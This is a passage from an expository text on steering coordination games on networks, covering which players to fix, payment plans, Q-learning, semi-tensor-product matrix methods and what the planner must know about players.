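- On a tree, the players next to the ends of the branches are always enough, though a smaller set may exist.

When everyone is linked to everyone else but thresholds differ, the planner should choose the players with the highest thresholds. Any player fixed on A has the same influence on the others, so choosing someone who would soon have joined anyway is wasteful. In Granovetter's second crowd, where only one of the 100 people riots, fixing the person with threshold 99 on rioting is enough to make the other 98 riot.

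Como and colleagues prove that, on a general network, deciding whether fixing a given number of players can be enough is NP-complete, even when everyone follows the majority. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each variable has one player for "true" and one for "false", and the planner can fix only one of each pair. The players who represent the formula's conditions all join A only if the planner's choices satisfy the whole formula.

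Adding the most useful player at each step can work badly because two players may achieve together what neither achieves alone. INRO missed the cheapest plan for the same reason. Como and colleagues note that earlier work on spreading an action from a fixed number of players avoided this problem by assuming random thresholds. Their own method instead starts with every player fixed at A and considers one random player at a time. If that player would choose A anyway, the planner can release them. The method occasionally fixes a released player's action again, so that the search can leave a set from which it can release nobody else. The rarer these reversals are, the more time the search spends at the smallest sets in the long run. In simulations, the method did better than choosing players by standard measures of centrality.

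The smallest set of players need not be the cheapest to pay. In the five-player example with everyone starting on B, at least two players must be fixed, and players 2 and 4 are enough. But paying these two to switch first costs 6 each, or 12 in total, while the plan that pays three players costs 8.

A planner may also want to change the chosen players' actions over time. Cao treats this as a Markov decision process, in which the planner sees everyone's current actions, sets those of the chosen players and tries to maximise the players' total payoff over time, with later payoffs counting for less. Cao solves it with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how good each choice is in each state. The estimates are guaranteed to converge to the right values only if the planner tries every choice in every state infinitely often. For populations in which nobody favours either action, or everyone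 has the same bias, this is possible exactly when play can get from all A to all B and back. The number of values to learn grows quickly with the number of players. With 20 players, 5 of them controlled, there are 2²⁰ states and 2⁵ choices in each, which makes more than 33 million values.

### The whole game as one matrix

The methods based on payments need monotone rules. Another approach works for any rule by listing all 2ⁿ states and recording what follows each of them. Take the two linked coordinators who swap actions when they start mismatched and revise together, with the states in the order AA, AB, BA, BB. Write the current state as a column of four numbers, with a 1 in the place of that state and 0 elsewhere. One step of play is then a multiplication,

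x(t+1) = L x(t),

by the matrix

| | AA now | AB now | BA now | BB now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AA next** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **AB next** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **BA next** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **BB next** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Play is thus a linear map, although best response itself is not linear. To build L from the players' separate rules, control theorists use the *semi-tensor product*, which multiplies matrices even if their sizes don't match. If M has q columns, N has m rows and α is the least common multiple of q and m, then

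M ⋉ N = (M ⊗ I_{α/q})(N ⊗ I_{α/m}),

where I is an identity matrix of the size shown and ⊗ replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the second matrix. For example, write A as the column (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). Their semi-tensor product is (0, 1, 0, 0), which is the column for the state AB.

The matrix L above has two 1s on its diagonal, and each marks an equilibrium. All four diagonal entries of L² are 1, and the two additional 1s correspond to AB and BA, which form a two-cycle. Higher powers of L show where every starting state leads.

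To study control, the planner writes one matrix for each action they can impose. If the planner always sets player 1 to A, the state BB leads to AB and then to AA. The planner can combine these matrices to find out whether any sequence of choices leads from one state to another, and which sequence is best.

*Matrix-Based Method for the Analysis and Control of Networked Evolutionary Games* (2023), a survey, analyzes a four-player game in which everyone copies the highest earner at the same time. The game's matrix has 16 columns, one for each state, and a 1 on the diagonal means that the state doesn't change. Four states have this property. Two are consensus states, and two are splits in which players 1 and 2 play one action and players 3 and 4 play the other. The other 12 states all lead to a consensus in one step, six to each. Play is therefore in a split only if it starts there, and a planner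 couldn't tell this from the list of equilibria alone. If players break ties at random, the columns contain probabilities instead of a single 1. The survey also covers games with delays, changing networks and players who drop out when they earn too little.

The method becomes impractical at about 30 players, where there are more than a billion states and the matrix has about 10¹⁸ entries. *Aggregation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics on Large-Scale Weighted Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the usual tests take on the order of 2³ⁿ steps for n players with two actions, which is about 10²⁷ for 30 players. Since nearly all the matrix entries are 0, a planner could avoid much of this by storing only the next state for each state, but the list would still double in length with every extra player.

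Wang and Wu make the matrix smaller by merging players who always act alike under simultaneous best response. Players in a merged group must start on the same action, which they always do if the planner begins at a consensus. They must also all give the same share of their link weight to any given group, and have the same connection to any players the planner controls. In the two groups of five players joined by a single link, merging the four players in each group who have no outside link leaves four players and 16 states instead of 1,024.

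### What the planner has to know

To calculate payments for best-responders, the planner needs to know the links, the current actions and each player's payoff table. For imitators, the planner also needs to know players' earnings, including those of players two links away from the player who receives the payment. If the network contains both types, the planner must also know which rule each player follows.

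A small error in one player's P can make a cheap plan fail. In the five-player example, the plan costing 8 relies on player 3 switching to A without payment once players 4 and 5 are on A. If player 3's P is 4 instead of 3, player 3 is tied at that point and stays on B. Player 2's payment of just over 1 is then too small, and only two of the five players end on A.

Under monotone rules, paying too much wastes money but never leads to fewer A-players. A planner who knows only the highest payment each best-responder might need can therefore safely offer that amount. The planner can also raise an offer slowly until the player switches, which reveals the player's threshold at little extra cost. This doesn't show whom to approach first, because that depends on how others would respond.

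Q-learning requires only the players' actions and total payoff as play goes on, so it can be used without knowing the links or payoff tables in advance. But it takes time to try every choice in every state, including choices that return the network to the bad equilibrium.

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a planner who doesn't know the players' preferences and estimates them from noisy responses to incentives. At each stage, the planner sets incentives as if the current estimates were correct, adding small random changes that shrink over time to keep learning. The planner aims to move the Nash equilibrium towards the outcome that is best for everyone.

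The players in that model choose from a continuous range of actions and have quadratic costs, so even a small change in an incentive changes what they do, and the planner can learn about their preferences from the size of the change. The planner learns much less from a player with only two actions. If an offer of 3 fails and an offer of 4 succeeds, the planner learns only that the required payment lies between them. Once the player's neighbours have switched too, the player may need no payment.
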